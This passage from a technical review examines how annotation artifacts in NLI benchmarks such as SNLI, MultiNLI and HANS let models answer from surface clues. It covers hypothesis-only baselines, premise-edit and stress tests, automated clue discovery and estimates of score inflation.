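Feng and colleagues seem to go too far in counting the whole gain as an artifact because the extra noun appears useless to people. If the last noun is "beach" and the hypothesis says that people are outdoors, the noun is good evidence for entailment. The result shows that a hypothesis-only test can miss clues, but 15% is probably too high an estimate of how many bad clues it misses.

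The premise alone can also contain clues. Saxon and colleagues tested a dataset that includes SNLI items in which people had edited both premises and hypotheses. A model given only the hypotheses scored 39.0%, close to the 33.9% from guessing, but a model given only the premises scored 41.9%. A premise-only test takes little extra work and is worth running whenever someone has written or edited the premises.

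A low hypothesis-only score can still be close to the full model's score. For *Adversarial NLI*, people wrote hypotheses until a model mislabelled one, over three rounds. Without premises, RoBERTa got 46.3% of the second round's test items and 42.8% of the third's, far below its 71.4% on SNLI. With premises, it got only 48.9% and 44.4%. Success on this test set is therefore weak evidence that a model can use a premise. The small gap doesn't mean that the hypotheses contain nearly all the relevant information, because RoBERTa models had mislabelled all the test items, which lowers the full model's score. A hypothesis-only score is easier to interpret beside both the guessing rate and the full model's score.

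### Whether a particular model ignores the premise

Even if Phan's 89.40% were right, it wouldn't show that the full model ignores premises. The hypothesis-only classifier is a separate model, trained differently, and the hypothesis was its only input. A full model could have learned to compare the two sentences instead. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where AI agents went wrong, also says that success on part of the input shows that a clue exists, but not that other models use it.

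In reading comprehension, for example, Elazar and colleagues found that models trained on the questions alone scored up to 98.5% on SQuAD2.0. Yet models given the full input changed their answers at least 97% of the time when the researchers replaced part of it with text from another item.

Agreement between the two models is also weak evidence that full models use the same clues as hypothesis-only ones, though Saxon and colleagues cite it in arguing this. Two models with accuracies of 90.6% and 71.6% would agree on about 66% of items even if their errors were unrelated, and the observed 70.0% is not much higher. The excess could also come from items that are easy for any model.

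To find out whether a full model uses the premise, one has to change the premise and see how the model responds. Deleting it doesn't work well because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, the model has never been given an input without a premise, so its answer may be due to the unfamiliar format.

#### An uninformative premise

In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) replaced every premise with "Something is happening." to remove its information while keeping the input format. They used 276 SNLI hypotheses from items that Gururangan and colleagues' fastText classifier had labelled correctly (easy items) and 285 from items it had labelled wrongly (hard items). A fine-tuned RoBERTa labelled 51.4% of the easy items and 28.1% of the hard ones correctly. The researchers take the 23.3-point difference as a measure of how often the model answers from the hypothesis alone.

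There is some logic to that. Suppose the model gives the same answer as fastText on a share *s* of the items and picks a label at random on the rest. By definition, fastText is right on every easy item and wrong on every hard one, so

accuracy on easy items = s + (1 − s)/3

accuracy on hard items = (1 − s)/3

and the difference is exactly *s*, or 23% for RoBERTa.

But a careful reader would answer "neutral" rather than pick at random, because nearly every hypothesis is neutral after the premise "Something is happening". The paper's accuracies for each label imply that 88 of the 276 easy items and 70 of the 285 hard ones are neutral. A model that always answered "neutral" would score 31.9% and 24.6%, a difference of 7.3 points without using any clue. If RoBERTa gave the same answer as fastText on a share *s* of the items and answered "neutral" on the rest, *s* would be about 17%.

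RoBERTa had learned clues from hypotheses, because giving the same answer every time would get at most 34.4% of the easy items right. This doesn't establish how often those clues decide its answers in normal use. With the real premises, it answered 98.9% of the easy items and 83.1% of the hard ones correctly. The premise must therefore have changed its answer on at least 47% of the easy items and 55% of the hard ones. A model may fall back on the hypothesis when the premise has no content but still use the premise when it does.

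Ignatev and colleagues also tested a method that turns the premise into images and asks GPT-4o to label the hypothesis against them. The difference for this method was 8.5 points, only about two standard errors.

#### A premise from another item

Elazar and colleagues instead gave each hypothesis a premise from another item chosen at random. They kept only the items that the model had originally labelled entailment or contradiction, tried five new premises for each and counted how often the answer changed. The answer should nearly always change to neutral, because the new premise is unrelated to the hypothesis. They checked 50 of the new pairs from MultiNLI and found that neutral was correct for all of them.

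When the premise was swapped, twelve models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed between 46.9% and 81.8% of their answers. RoBERTa-large changed 69.8%. The unchanged answers could mean that the models often ignore the premise, but they could also come from a tendency to label unrelated sentences as contradictions. Earlier results on fact-checking data showed this tendency in models trained on pairs that describe a shared event. Such a model would keep its answer of "contradiction" after the swap even if it used both premises. Reporting the unchanged answers separately for entailment and contradiction would help, because this tendency can't explain an entailment that stays an entailment.

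The test can also be too lenient. Elazar and colleagues note that a model could pass by checking for shared words, since random pairs have few.

SNLI was left out because the expected label was right for only 70% of its random pairs. SNLI treats both sentences in a pair as descriptions of the same photo, and many of its captions are about a man, a woman or a child. A randomly chosen caption about a man at a chalkboard therefore contradicts a hypothesis about a person walking over rough ground.

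#### An edited premise

Srikanth and Rudinger avoided that problem by rewriting premises by hand. They chose SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, because these were likely to contain clues. One researcher then edited each premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. In one item, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a lush green field. The new premise put the girl on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which made the hypothesis an entailment.

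They made 50 edits for each of the six possible changes of label and tested a RoBERTa-base trained on ordinary SNLI pairs.

| Original label | New label | Accuracy on edited items |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

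The 73% average is strong evidence that RoBERTa can override the clues in a hypothesis, even though a hypothesis-only version of it scores 70%. A model that ignored premises would have kept its old answers and got few of these items right. The bag-of-words model, which was also given both sentences, got only 16% right.

RoBERTa got 91% on the ordinary test set and 73% on the pairs with edited premises. Some of that gap comes from debatable labels. A second researcher labelled the edited pairs without seeing the intended answers and agreed with about 85% of them (kappa = 0.78). The rest of the gap could come from the model relying on clues in the hypothesis, or from the edited premises being harder than ordinary captions.

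Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but the model labeled only 21 of the 50 items that changed from neutral to entailment correctly. The model may have learned to associate an added purpose or quality with neutral, or the new premises may have only hinted at the added detail instead of stating it. The wrong answers would help to narrow this down, since a model relying on that association should answer "neutral" rather than "contradiction".

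## Testing which words push a model towards which label

In ordinary test items, the clues in the wording usually agree with the correct label, so a right answer doesn't show whether the model used them. Researchers therefore build items in which a clue points to one label but the meaning of the sentences requires another. A model that relies on the clue will make errors on these items, and most of its wrong answers should be the label the clue points to. Many of these tests date from 2018 and 2019, and most of the models in them are obsolete, but the tests are still useful because they show that wrong answers can be any of the three labels, depending on how the items differ from ordinary ones.

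### From a hundred errors to a set of stress tests

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, began with 100 MultiNLI errors by a 2017 model of Nie and Bansal's, then the best of its type. It was a sentence encoder, which converts the premise and the hypothesis into separate lists of numbers and compares them only afterwards. They sorted the errors by probable cause:

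- Word overlap (29%): many shared words led the model to entailment, or very few led it to neutral when the answer was entailment.
- Negation (13%): words such as "no" and "not" led it to contradiction.
- Real-world knowledge (12%)
- Ambiguity (6%): the right answer was unclear to people too.
- Antonyms (5%): the model missed a contradiction that rested on a pair of opposites, such as "show" and "hide".
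- Numbers (4%)
- A premise much longer than the hypothesis (3%)
- Bad grammar or spelling (3%)
- No obvious cause (26%)

Like Phan's three patterns, these are guesses from reading through models' errors without a comparison group, but Naik and colleagues then tested most of them. For three of the tests, they took every item in MultiNLI's development set and added a clause that is always true. Such a clause doesn't change what the premise or hypothesis claims, so the correct label stays the same. They added "and true is true" to the hypothesis to reduce word overlap, "and false is not true" to the hypothesis to introduce a negation, and "and true is true" five times to the premise to make it longer.

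The table gives accuracy in the matched genres for Nie and Bansal's model (the "stacked encoder") and a competing model from the same year that learns which words to give more weight (the "gated encoder").

| Test | Stacked encoder | Gated encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| "and true is true" in the hypothesis | 47.2% | 58.3% |
| "and false is not true" in the hypothesis | 39.5% | 52.4% |
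| "and true is true" five times in the premise | 48.2% | 63.7% |
| Antonyms | 15.1% | 11.6% |

People handled the odd sentences much better. Annotators' labels matched the originals 91% of the time when the hypothesis contained "and true is true", and 85% of the time when the premise was padded.

On the original items, about a third of each model's errors were false neutrals, meaning entailments or contradictions that the model labelled neutral. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis raised that share to 43% for the stacked encoder and 85% for the gated one. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives false neutrals as a percentage of all items. For the gated encoder, they rose from 9% to 35% while other errors fell from 18% to 6%, so it clearly moved towards neutral. For the stacked encoder, they rose from 9% to 23%, but other errors also rose, from 17% to 30%, so the clause seems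 to have disrupted its predictions more generally.

In the negation test, false neutrals increased for all the models, but false contradictions did not. This is surprising, because false contradictions should increase if "not" pushes a model towards contradiction. Naik and colleagues suggest that the other new words, "false", "is" and "true", had a stronger effect than "not" because they reduced the word overlap. That is plausible, but the clause adds a negation and reduces overlap at the same time, so the test can't show how strong either effect is. The outcome also depends on the model and its training data. When Bhullar added the same clause to SNLI items, ELECTRA-small overused contradiction even more than neutral.

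Padding the premise also raised the share of false neutrals, to 46% of errors for the stacked encoder and 66% for the gated one. Naik and colleagues again attribute this to lower similarity between the sentences. But the padding doesn't remove any premise words that match words in the hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that a sentence encoder has to compress the premise into a fixed-length vector, so 20 extra words leave less room for the relevant ones. If so, the result may not apply to models that read both sentences together.

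### When nearly all the words match

For the antonym test, Naik and colleagues took sentences from the development set, replaced one noun or adjective in each with its opposite, and used the original sentence as the premise. All 1,561 pairs in the matched genres had the label contradiction. The stacked encoder got 15.1% of them right. It labelled about 80% of the contradictions it missed as entailment and 20% as neutral, so it labelled roughly 68% of all the pairs as entailment. The gated encoder labelled 99.8% of the contradictions it missed as entailment.

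Some of the labels are wrong, because replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always produce a contradiction. At least two of three annotators accepted the label for 86 of 100 sampled pairs. Even if the other 14% were all mislabelled, that would explain only a small part of an 85% error rate.

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, ran a similar test on SNLI. They made each hypothesis by changing one word or short phrase in a premise from the training set. A synonym or a more general word gave an entailment, and an incompatible word gave a contradiction, as when "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". Every new word occurred in SNLI's training data. Three workers checked each pair, assuming that both sentences described the same event. This left 7,164 contradictions,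 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs.

The items are easier for people than SNLI's own, with an estimated human accuracy of 94.1%. Models trained on SNLI did much worse on them:

| Model | SNLI test set | One-word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM plus a dictionary of word relations) | 88.6% | 83.5% |

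A model that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4% and beat all four, so these totals can mislead. The results by type of word are more informative. ESIM got 96.1% of the colour changes right, but only 21.0% of the ordinal numbers ("fifth" and "16th") and 3.3% of the planets. It got 40.2% right when its training data had no contradiction with the same two words in the same positions, 70.6% when there were one to four such examples, and 91.4% when there were five to nine. ESIM had evidently learned many particular pairs of incompatible words without learning to handle new pairs.

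Glockner and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the models chose. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, and they attribute such scores to word overlap rather than knowledge of synonyms. That explanation would fit the antonym test, where most missed contradictions were labelled as entailments. But the models also lacked information about how words relate. KIM, which adds information to ESIM about which words are opposites, synonyms or members of the same category, scored 18 points higher. A model without the information that Mars and Venus are different planets has little basis for predicting "contradiction", whether or not it relies on word overlap.

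McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, largely avoided this problem by using simple words and changing only how they fit together. Their test set, HANS, targets three rules that a model might have learned, each a special case of the one before:

- The premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
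- The premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
- The premise entails any complete clause or phrase in it. This fails for "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

For each rule, HANS has five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. Each template has 1,000 examples, which makes 30,000 in total. The premise entails the hypothesis in exactly half of them.

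Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, labelled nearly every HANS item as entailment. On the half where the correct label was non-entailment, most scores were under 10%. BERT got 0% on items that swapped the subject and object, and 39% on items like the one that pairs "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with "The actor saw the doctor". Crowdworkers' accuracy on HANS was only 76%, but they did equally well on both halves. Expert annotators got 97%. The difficulty of the sentences alone therefore doesn't explain the models' lean towards entailment.

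Training on MultiNLI encourages models to learn the first rule, the one about overlap. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training items that support it and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model could handle those by learning a second shortcut for negation while keeping the overlap rule.

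HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a non-entailed hypothesis was neutral or contradictory. It can therefore show a pull towards entailment, but not whether a model would otherwise have chosen neutral or contradiction. Later encoders do better on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) measured accuracy of about 52% for BERT-base and 74% for RoBERTa-base. Always answering "entailment" would get 50%.

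### When a single word or a pair of words is the clue

The most direct way to test whether a word pushes a model towards a label is to add it to items with a different label. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, searched for words that make ESIM answer wrongly when placed before the hypothesis. The search started with "the" and used the gradient of the loss to choose replacements that pushed the model towards a wrong label. It found "nobody" and "no" for entailments, "cats" and "cat" for neutral items, and "joyously" and "celebrating" for contradictions. In SNLI, the first four words occur mainly in contradictions and the last two mainly in neutral hypotheses.

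They then added these words to SNLI development items and tested ELECTRA-small, which they had not used in the search. As a control, they added random words from SNLI.

| Correct label | Added word | Answered E | Answered N | Answered C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Entailment | Random | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| Entailment | Clue | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| Neutral | None | 7% | 87% | 6% |
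| Neutral | Random | 6% | 84% | 10% |
| Neutral | Clue | 1% | 26% | 74% |
| Contradiction | None | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Contradiction | Random | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| Contradiction | Clue | 1% | 16% | 84% |

The neutral items are the best evidence here that particular words pull ELECTRA-small towards contradiction. Words such as "cats" led it to call 74% of these items contradictions, compared with 10% for random words. The entailments are harder to interpret because a person might well take "nobody" or "no" as a denial, as in the altered hypothesis "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". Verma and Agarwal kept the original labels without asking people to check them, so some of the 41% may be reasonable answers to garbled sentences.

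Random words moved 14% of the entailments to neutral. This looks like the same effect as with "and true is true", since a random word usually has no match in the premise. Some of these changes may be correct, because a hypothesis that mentions diners, for example, goes beyond a premise that doesn't.

Contradictions hardly changed, with only 8% moving to neutral. Verma and Agarwal think this is because contradictions contain more giveaway words of their own, which outweigh the added one. Logic alone may explain it, since an extra word can easily stop a hypothesis from being entailed but rarely makes a false one possible. In one of their items, a person is falling through the ionosphere, and adding "anxiously" leaves that just as false.

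A phrase can have the same effect in a grammatical sentence. Naik and colleagues also built a test from sentences with numbers. In one example, a premise about 350 pounds of cement entails "less than 750 pounds". Two models shared 4,337 errors on this test. In 78% of these they wrongly answered "entailment", as expected given the high word overlap. Most of the other shared errors were entailments containing "more than" or "less than" that the models labelled as contradictions, possibly because MultiNLI's writers often used those phrases to make a sentence false.

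The clue can also be a pair of words, one in each sentence. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, took SNLI contradictions that rested on antonyms, such as a soccer game at sunset and a basketball game at sunrise, and swapped the two words. The correct label stays the same, and so did the 94.6% accuracy of the Decomposable Attention model. But its answers depended on how it had met the swapped pair in training:

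- If the pair had occurred mostly in contradictions, it got 543 of 551 items right.
- If the pair had occurred mostly in neutral items, it got 21 of 26 right and called the other five neutral.
- If the pair had never occurred in that order, it got 20 of 40 right, and called 12 entailment and 8 neutral.

Since most of the pairs had occurred mainly in contradictions, relying on the pair's usual label was enough for a high score.

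ESIM also looked robust, falling only from 97.0% to 93.3% after the swap. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues then made small changes that did alter the correct label for about half the items. For example, with a premise about an elderly woman on a bench, they changed "A young mother sits down" to "An aged mother sits down", which turns a contradiction into a neutral item. ESIM got 131 of 294 such items wrong, and in 100 of those errors it kept its old answer. It was stable in the first test partly because it did not react to the change.

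### Neutral is one fallback among several

Taken together, these tests suggest that the label a model falls back on depends on the item:

- Towards entailment, when nearly all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise, even if one word or the word order changes the meaning.
- Towards contradiction, when the hypothesis contains a word or phrase that was common in contradictions, such as "nobody", "cats" or "less than".
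- Towards neutral, when the hypothesis contains words with no match in the premise or, at least for sentence encoders, when the premise is long and padded.
- Towards the usual label of a word pair, when the model met that pair often in training.

These are tendencies, and they can conflict. The clause "and false is not true" adds a negation and lowers the overlap, and it affected different models differently. Low overlap doesn't always lead to a neutral label, because models trained on pairs that describe a shared event often label unrelated evidence a contradiction.

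The same variety appears in what models do with contradictions they miss:

| Model and items | Called entailment | Called neutral |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, ordinary SNLI items (Phan) | 22% | 78% |
| Stacked encoder, antonyms (Naik and colleagues) | 80% | 20% |
| Gated encoder, antonyms (Naik and colleagues) | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, hypotheses by GPT-4 (*FinNLI*) | 27% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, hypotheses by Llama (*FinNLI*) | 22% | 78% |
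| Llama 2, mathematical text (*Math Natural Language Inference*) | 3% | 97% |
| Four language models, Indian languages (*VakyArth*) | 70% | 30% |

The last four rows concern large language models that answered from a prompt. Nobody changed the words in those items to see what happened, so the error tables show which wrong labels the models chose but can't prove that a particular clue caused those errors.

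On the financial text in *FinNLI*, Llama 3.1 70B was biased towards entailment whether GPT-4 or Llama had written the hypotheses. It labelled 209 of 490 neutral items as entailment when GPT-4 had written the hypotheses, and 195 of 505 when Llama had. Word overlap is unlikely to be the main cause, because a premise and its hypothesis share fewer words on average in *FinNLI* than in SNLI. The researchers read 60 of the errors and found that the model often chose entailment when the hypothesis added something plausible that the premise had not stated. For example, one premise says that a company will "be economically prudent", and the hypothesis adds that it will prioritise cost-effective decisions to secure its long-term finances. The researchers judged 44% of the 60 items to be ambiguous, so not all of them are clear model errors.

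*Math Natural Language Inference* illustrates how much the label a model wrongly favours depends on the items. When mathematically trained people wrote the hypotheses, Llama 3 called 35% of the neutral pairs contradictions and 16% entailments. When GPT-4 wrote them, Llama 3 called 52% of the neutral pairs entailments and none of them contradictions, though it still got 48% right, the same as before. Some of the second set's neutral labels are probably wrong, because they record what GPT-4 intended and the mathematicians agreed with only 83% of its labels overall. But that wouldn't explain why the false contradictions disappeared.

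In one pair from the human-written set, the premise is that an object is known to have a property "in the nilpotent case", and the hypothesis is that the object is not known to have that property. Language models labelled this pair a contradiction because they ignored the restriction. The pair combines high word overlap with a negation, much like the exceptions in MultiNLI that McCoy and colleagues describe.

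Of the models in these studies, Llama 2 comes closest to having a tendency to label contradictions as neutral. On the human-written pairs, it labelled 35 of 93 contradictions as neutral, but only 6 neutral pairs as contradictions. It also overused entailment, though, so its overall tendency was away from contradiction. The count of neutral answers may also be too high, because the script that parsed the models' replies recorded "neutral" whenever it found no clear answer.

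*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026) reported the opposite error for figurative and indirect language in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Models labelled 53.8% of the contradictions as entailment and 23.1% as neutral, and got the other 23.1% right. In one example, a teacher congratulates a pupil who has passed an exam, saying that he has conquered a fort. Read literally, the remark entails that he won a real fort, but a Hindi speaker knows that he didn't.

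The errors probably come from literal reading rather than from any particular word. When models answered wrongly in a multiple-choice version of the test, they picked the literal meaning 59% of the time, against 33% by chance. Singh and colleagues also removed items that a model could solve from surface clues, which makes the remaining items harder than everyday speech. Their figures are good evidence that the errors lean towards literal meanings, but would overstate how often such errors occur in normal use.

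When models miss a contradiction, they usually predict neutral on ordinary items, but entailment when the sentences are nearly identical or a literal reading supports the hypothesis. A model that makes many contradiction-to-neutral (C→N) errors on SNLI could therefore make mostly contradiction-to-entailment (C→E) errors on a test built from antonyms.

### Building a test for one clue

One way to test whether "couch" pushes a model towards contradiction is to replace it in the earlier entailment, where the premise has two dogs asleep on a sofa and the hypothesis has pets on a couch. "Sofa" would be a poor replacement because it removes the suspected clue but also adds a word that matches the premise. "Settee" is better because, like "couch", it doesn't appear in the premise. However, it is a rarer word and the model may handle it less well, so it would be sensible to try several replacements.

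The published tests suggest some further rules:

1. Choose items whose correct label differs from the clue's label. Use all three labels in similar numbers where possible, and report what a model would score by always giving the same answer.
2. Change one thing at a time, and make the same kind of change with a control word. A control for "nobody" should be another word that fits the grammar of the sentence.
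3. Include some edits that keep the correct label and some that change it. A model that ignores every edit will pass a test made only of the first type.
4. Ask at least three people to label a sample of the altered items without seeing the intended label. Better still, have them check every item and drop those on which they disagree.
5. Report the answers for each correct label before and after the change, and count unreadable replies separately. Record the probabilities too, because a clue can shift them without changing the answer.
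6. Use more than one wording. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple model on items with "and false is not true", and its accuracy on that test rose from 51% to 69%. With "green is not red" instead, it got only 49%.

The same items are tested with and without the added word, so the analysis can use just those whose predicted label changed. If adding a word moves 40 items to contradiction and 12 away from it, the surplus is 28, with a standard error of √52, or about 7. The word has clearly had an effect, but the analysis must subtract the control word's surplus before attributing the effect to the clue. If the control word's surplus is 20, most of the shift comes from adding any word at all.

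### Finding and checking clues automatically

Hand-built tests cover only the clues that someone thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search in August 2026 with a system called UNMASK, which works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training items without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation.
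2. The system runs the code on 5,000 items and keeps patterns that are linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It looks at items where the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. If the trained model gives the pattern's label more often there than on items without the pattern, the pattern goes forward.
4. GPT-4o rewrites items to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. The pattern counts as a clue the model uses if removing it lowers the probability of the pattern's label by more than 3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

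The third step needs no rewriting, so anyone with a labelled dataset can run it with little effort. But it can't rule out that something else in those items causes the errors, which is why the fourth step matters.

For MultiNLI, the system selected ten patterns, including three forms of word overlap linked to entailment, negation in the hypothesis linked to contradiction, and hypothesis length linked to neutral. These largely match what researchers had found by hand. The final step confirmed nine of the ten for BERT-base but only six for RoBERTa-base. Three patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa.

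One pattern affected neither model, although it was very strongly linked to a label. When the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", the odds of the associated label are ten times higher, compared with 2.9 times higher for "never" alone.

In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, six did not keep the correct label. If each of those six had lowered the model's probability by 50 points, they alone would produce an average drop of 3 points, enough to reach the threshold. Small effects are therefore doubtful, but large ones should be reliable. When an item contains several patterns, the system removes them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on each one's effect.

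A model may also rely on certain words even when the test result is negative. On film reviews, the system found strong links between words and labels but confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words of praise are part of what makes a review positive. But a rewrite that removes one word of praise and keeps the review positive will usually contain another, so the model's answer can stay the same even if it relies entirely on such words. The same could happen in NLI when GPT-4o replaces one negation with another that the code doesn't cover.

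## How much of a benchmark score the clues explain

SNLI's training and test pairs come from the same collection of captions and the same pool of workers, so a clue that predicts the label in the training data predicts it about as well in the test data. If 81% of the training hypotheses containing "couch" are contradictions, roughly 81% of those in the test set will be too. A model that labels every test hypothesis containing the word a contradiction will then be right about four times in five.

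Gururangan and colleagues concluded in 2018 that annotation artifacts inflate model performance. The most useful definition of inflation is the amount by which the same model's score would drop on similar items whose clues carried no information about the label. This amount can differ greatly between models on the same test.

Apart from the clues, a score can also be too high because the test items were in the model's pre-training data. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, trained two language models from scratch and measured how much of each test item also occurred in the training text. Leaving out the overlapping items made virtually no difference to the models' scores on SNLI or MultiNLI.

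### The split into easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set with their fastText classifier, which had seen only hypotheses. Items it labelled correctly were easy and the rest were hard. They then tested three models trained on full pairs. The Decomposable Attention model (DAM) got 84.7% of all SNLI test items right, 92.4% of the easy ones and 69.4% of the hard ones. Since fastText's accuracy was 67%, the easy items are 67% of the test set, and the two scores combine to give the total:

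0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4 = 61.9 + 22.9 = 84.8

The small difference from 84.7 is due to rounding. On MultiNLI's matched genres, DAM got 72.0% overall, 85.3% on easy items and 55.8% on hard ones.

Gururangan and colleagues correctly write that most of the models' success comes from the easy items, but most of the items are easy. Easy items accounted for 73% of DAM's correct answers (61.9 of 84.8 percentage points), and would have accounted for 67% if DAM had been equally accurate on easy and hard items.

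fastText could score 67% on SNLI even if only half the items contained a usable clue. A classifier that labelled those items correctly and guessed the rest would get a third of its guesses right, which brings its total to 67%. For MultiNLI, where fastText scored 53.9%, the same reasoning gives about 31% of items.

### Why the 23-point gap is not the inflation

DAM scores 23 points higher on easy items than on hard ones. But if its hard score of 69.4 were its true ability, its overall score of 84.7 would be inflated by only about 15 points. There are good reasons to think the hard score underestimates its ability, which would make the inflation smaller than that.

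The hard items are those on which the clues failed, so many of their clues point to a wrong label. Of 100 hypotheses containing "no", about 84 are contradictions. If a classifier labels all 100 as contradictions, those 84 become easy items and the other 16 become hard ones, so none of the hard hypotheses containing "no" is a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues call this a new artifact and warn that removing easy items from training data would create it. In a test set, it lowers the score of a model that leans even slightly towards contradiction.

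Wrong and disputed labels are also more common among the hard items, because a classifier is less likely to match a wrong label. If all the gold labels overturned in ChaosNLI (3.8% of SNLI's development set) are wrong, and fastText matches a third of them by chance, then wrong labels would make up 7.7% of the hard items and 1.9% of the easy ones. A model that used no clues and always gave the right answer would then score 92.3% on hard items and 98.1% on easy ones, a gap of nearly 6 points.

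Several studies suggest that the items models find hardest often have doubtful labels:

- *MERGE* (2025) reports 30 items from SNLI and MultiNLI that all its models got wrong, and people's labels varied widely on 66% of them. In one, two people sign copies of books, and the hypothesis is that they are signing "their latest novel". Three of five annotators chose entailment, although the premise doesn't say that the book is their latest.
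- Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the MultiNLI errors made by Llama 3.1 405B and found some ambiguity in every one.
- In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 language models disagreed with the gold label on 38 MultiNLI items and 8 SNLI items. If their errors had been unrelated, there would probably have been no such item. Some of these items may simply be difficult, but wrong gold labels would produce the same result.

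The score on easy items is also hard to interpret, because a model can solve an item by inference even if a clue would have been enough. Srikanth and Rudinger found with their edited premises that RoBERTa can override such clues. On the unedited test items, a model given both sentences was generally more confident of the correct label than one given only the hypothesis, so the premise contributed at least to the model's confidence.

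### A rough estimate from the same figures

The split can still give a rough estimate of inflation. If the three labels were equally common and the clues uninformative, a hypothesis-only classifier would be right a third of the time. A third of the items would then be easy and two thirds hard. With DAM's accuracy on each group unchanged, its total would be

1/3 × 92.4 + 2/3 × 69.4 = 77.1

which is nearly 8 points below its actual score. More generally, if *h* is the accuracy of the hypothesis-only classifier,

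estimated inflation = (h − 1/3) × (accuracy on easy items − accuracy on hard items)

The table applies this to results from 2018 to 2026. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model and test | Easy | Hard | Gap | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM, SNLI (2018) | 92.4% | 69.4% | 23.0 | 7.7 |
| DIIN, SNLI (2018) | 93.4% | 72.7% | 20.7 | 7.0 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI (2019) | 96.5% | 84.7% | 11.8 | 4.0 |
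| RoBERTa, SNLI sample (2025) | 98.9% | 83.1% | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o, SNLI sample (2025) | 96.3% | 85.6% | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| DAM, MultiNLI (2018) | 85.3% | 55.8% | 29.5 | 6.1 |
| DIIN, MultiNLI (2018) | 87.6% | 64.1% | 23.5 | 4.8 |
| OLMo 3 32B, MultiNLI (2026) | 93.6% | 87.4% | 6.2 | 1.3 |

The 2018 scores are from Gururangan and colleagues, whose best model was DIIN. The 2019 score on hard items is from *Adversarial NLI*, by Nie and colleagues, and the easy score follows from that score and RoBERTa's overall score of 92.6%. The 2025 scores are from Ignatev and colleagues, who used small samples, so those gaps have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The two RoBERTa results are therefore compatible. The OLMo scores are from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), who made their own split with a similar classifier and corrected the model's scores for a general preference for one answer.

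DAM's gap is larger on MultiNLI than on SNLI, but its MultiNLI score is estimated to be less inflated because MultiNLI's clues point to the right label less often. The 2018 scores on hard items are long out of date, since the best model then got 72.7% of SNLI's hard items right and RoBERTa reached 84.7% a year later. OLMo's gap on MultiNLI is so small that wrong and disputed labels could account for most of it.

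On hard items, where the clues in the hypothesis are misleading, GPT-4o did worst when the correct label was neutral. It got 74.3% of those items right, compared with 86.8% of the entailments and 92.1% of the contradictions.

The formula assumes that easy and hard items differ only in whether the clue is right. Disputed labels among the hard items make the estimate too high. Clues that the simple classifier missed make it too low, because they can still help a model on the hard items. Word overlap may be one such clue. Ignatev and colleagues ranked the hypotheses for each premise by how much of its wording they shared, then labelled the closest an entailment and the most distant a contradiction. This method got 44.6% of the hard items right and 39.1% of the easy ones. They take this as a sign that overlap is a stronger clue among hard items, but the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors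 and could be due to chance.

### What a better estimate needs

Measuring score inflation properly requires new items with premises like the originals and hypotheses that contain the known clues equally often under each label. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the original corpus should get about a third of the new items right. If it does much better, the clues are still informative.

People also need to label the new items without seeing the intended answers, because the items may be harder for everyone. Suppose a model falls from 90% on the old test to 80% on the new one, while people fall from 92% to 87%. About 5 of the model's 10 lost points are then probably due to harder items, and the other 5 or so to the missing clues. A model might also do worse on any unfamiliar text, so a second set of new items with the usual clues would be a useful control.

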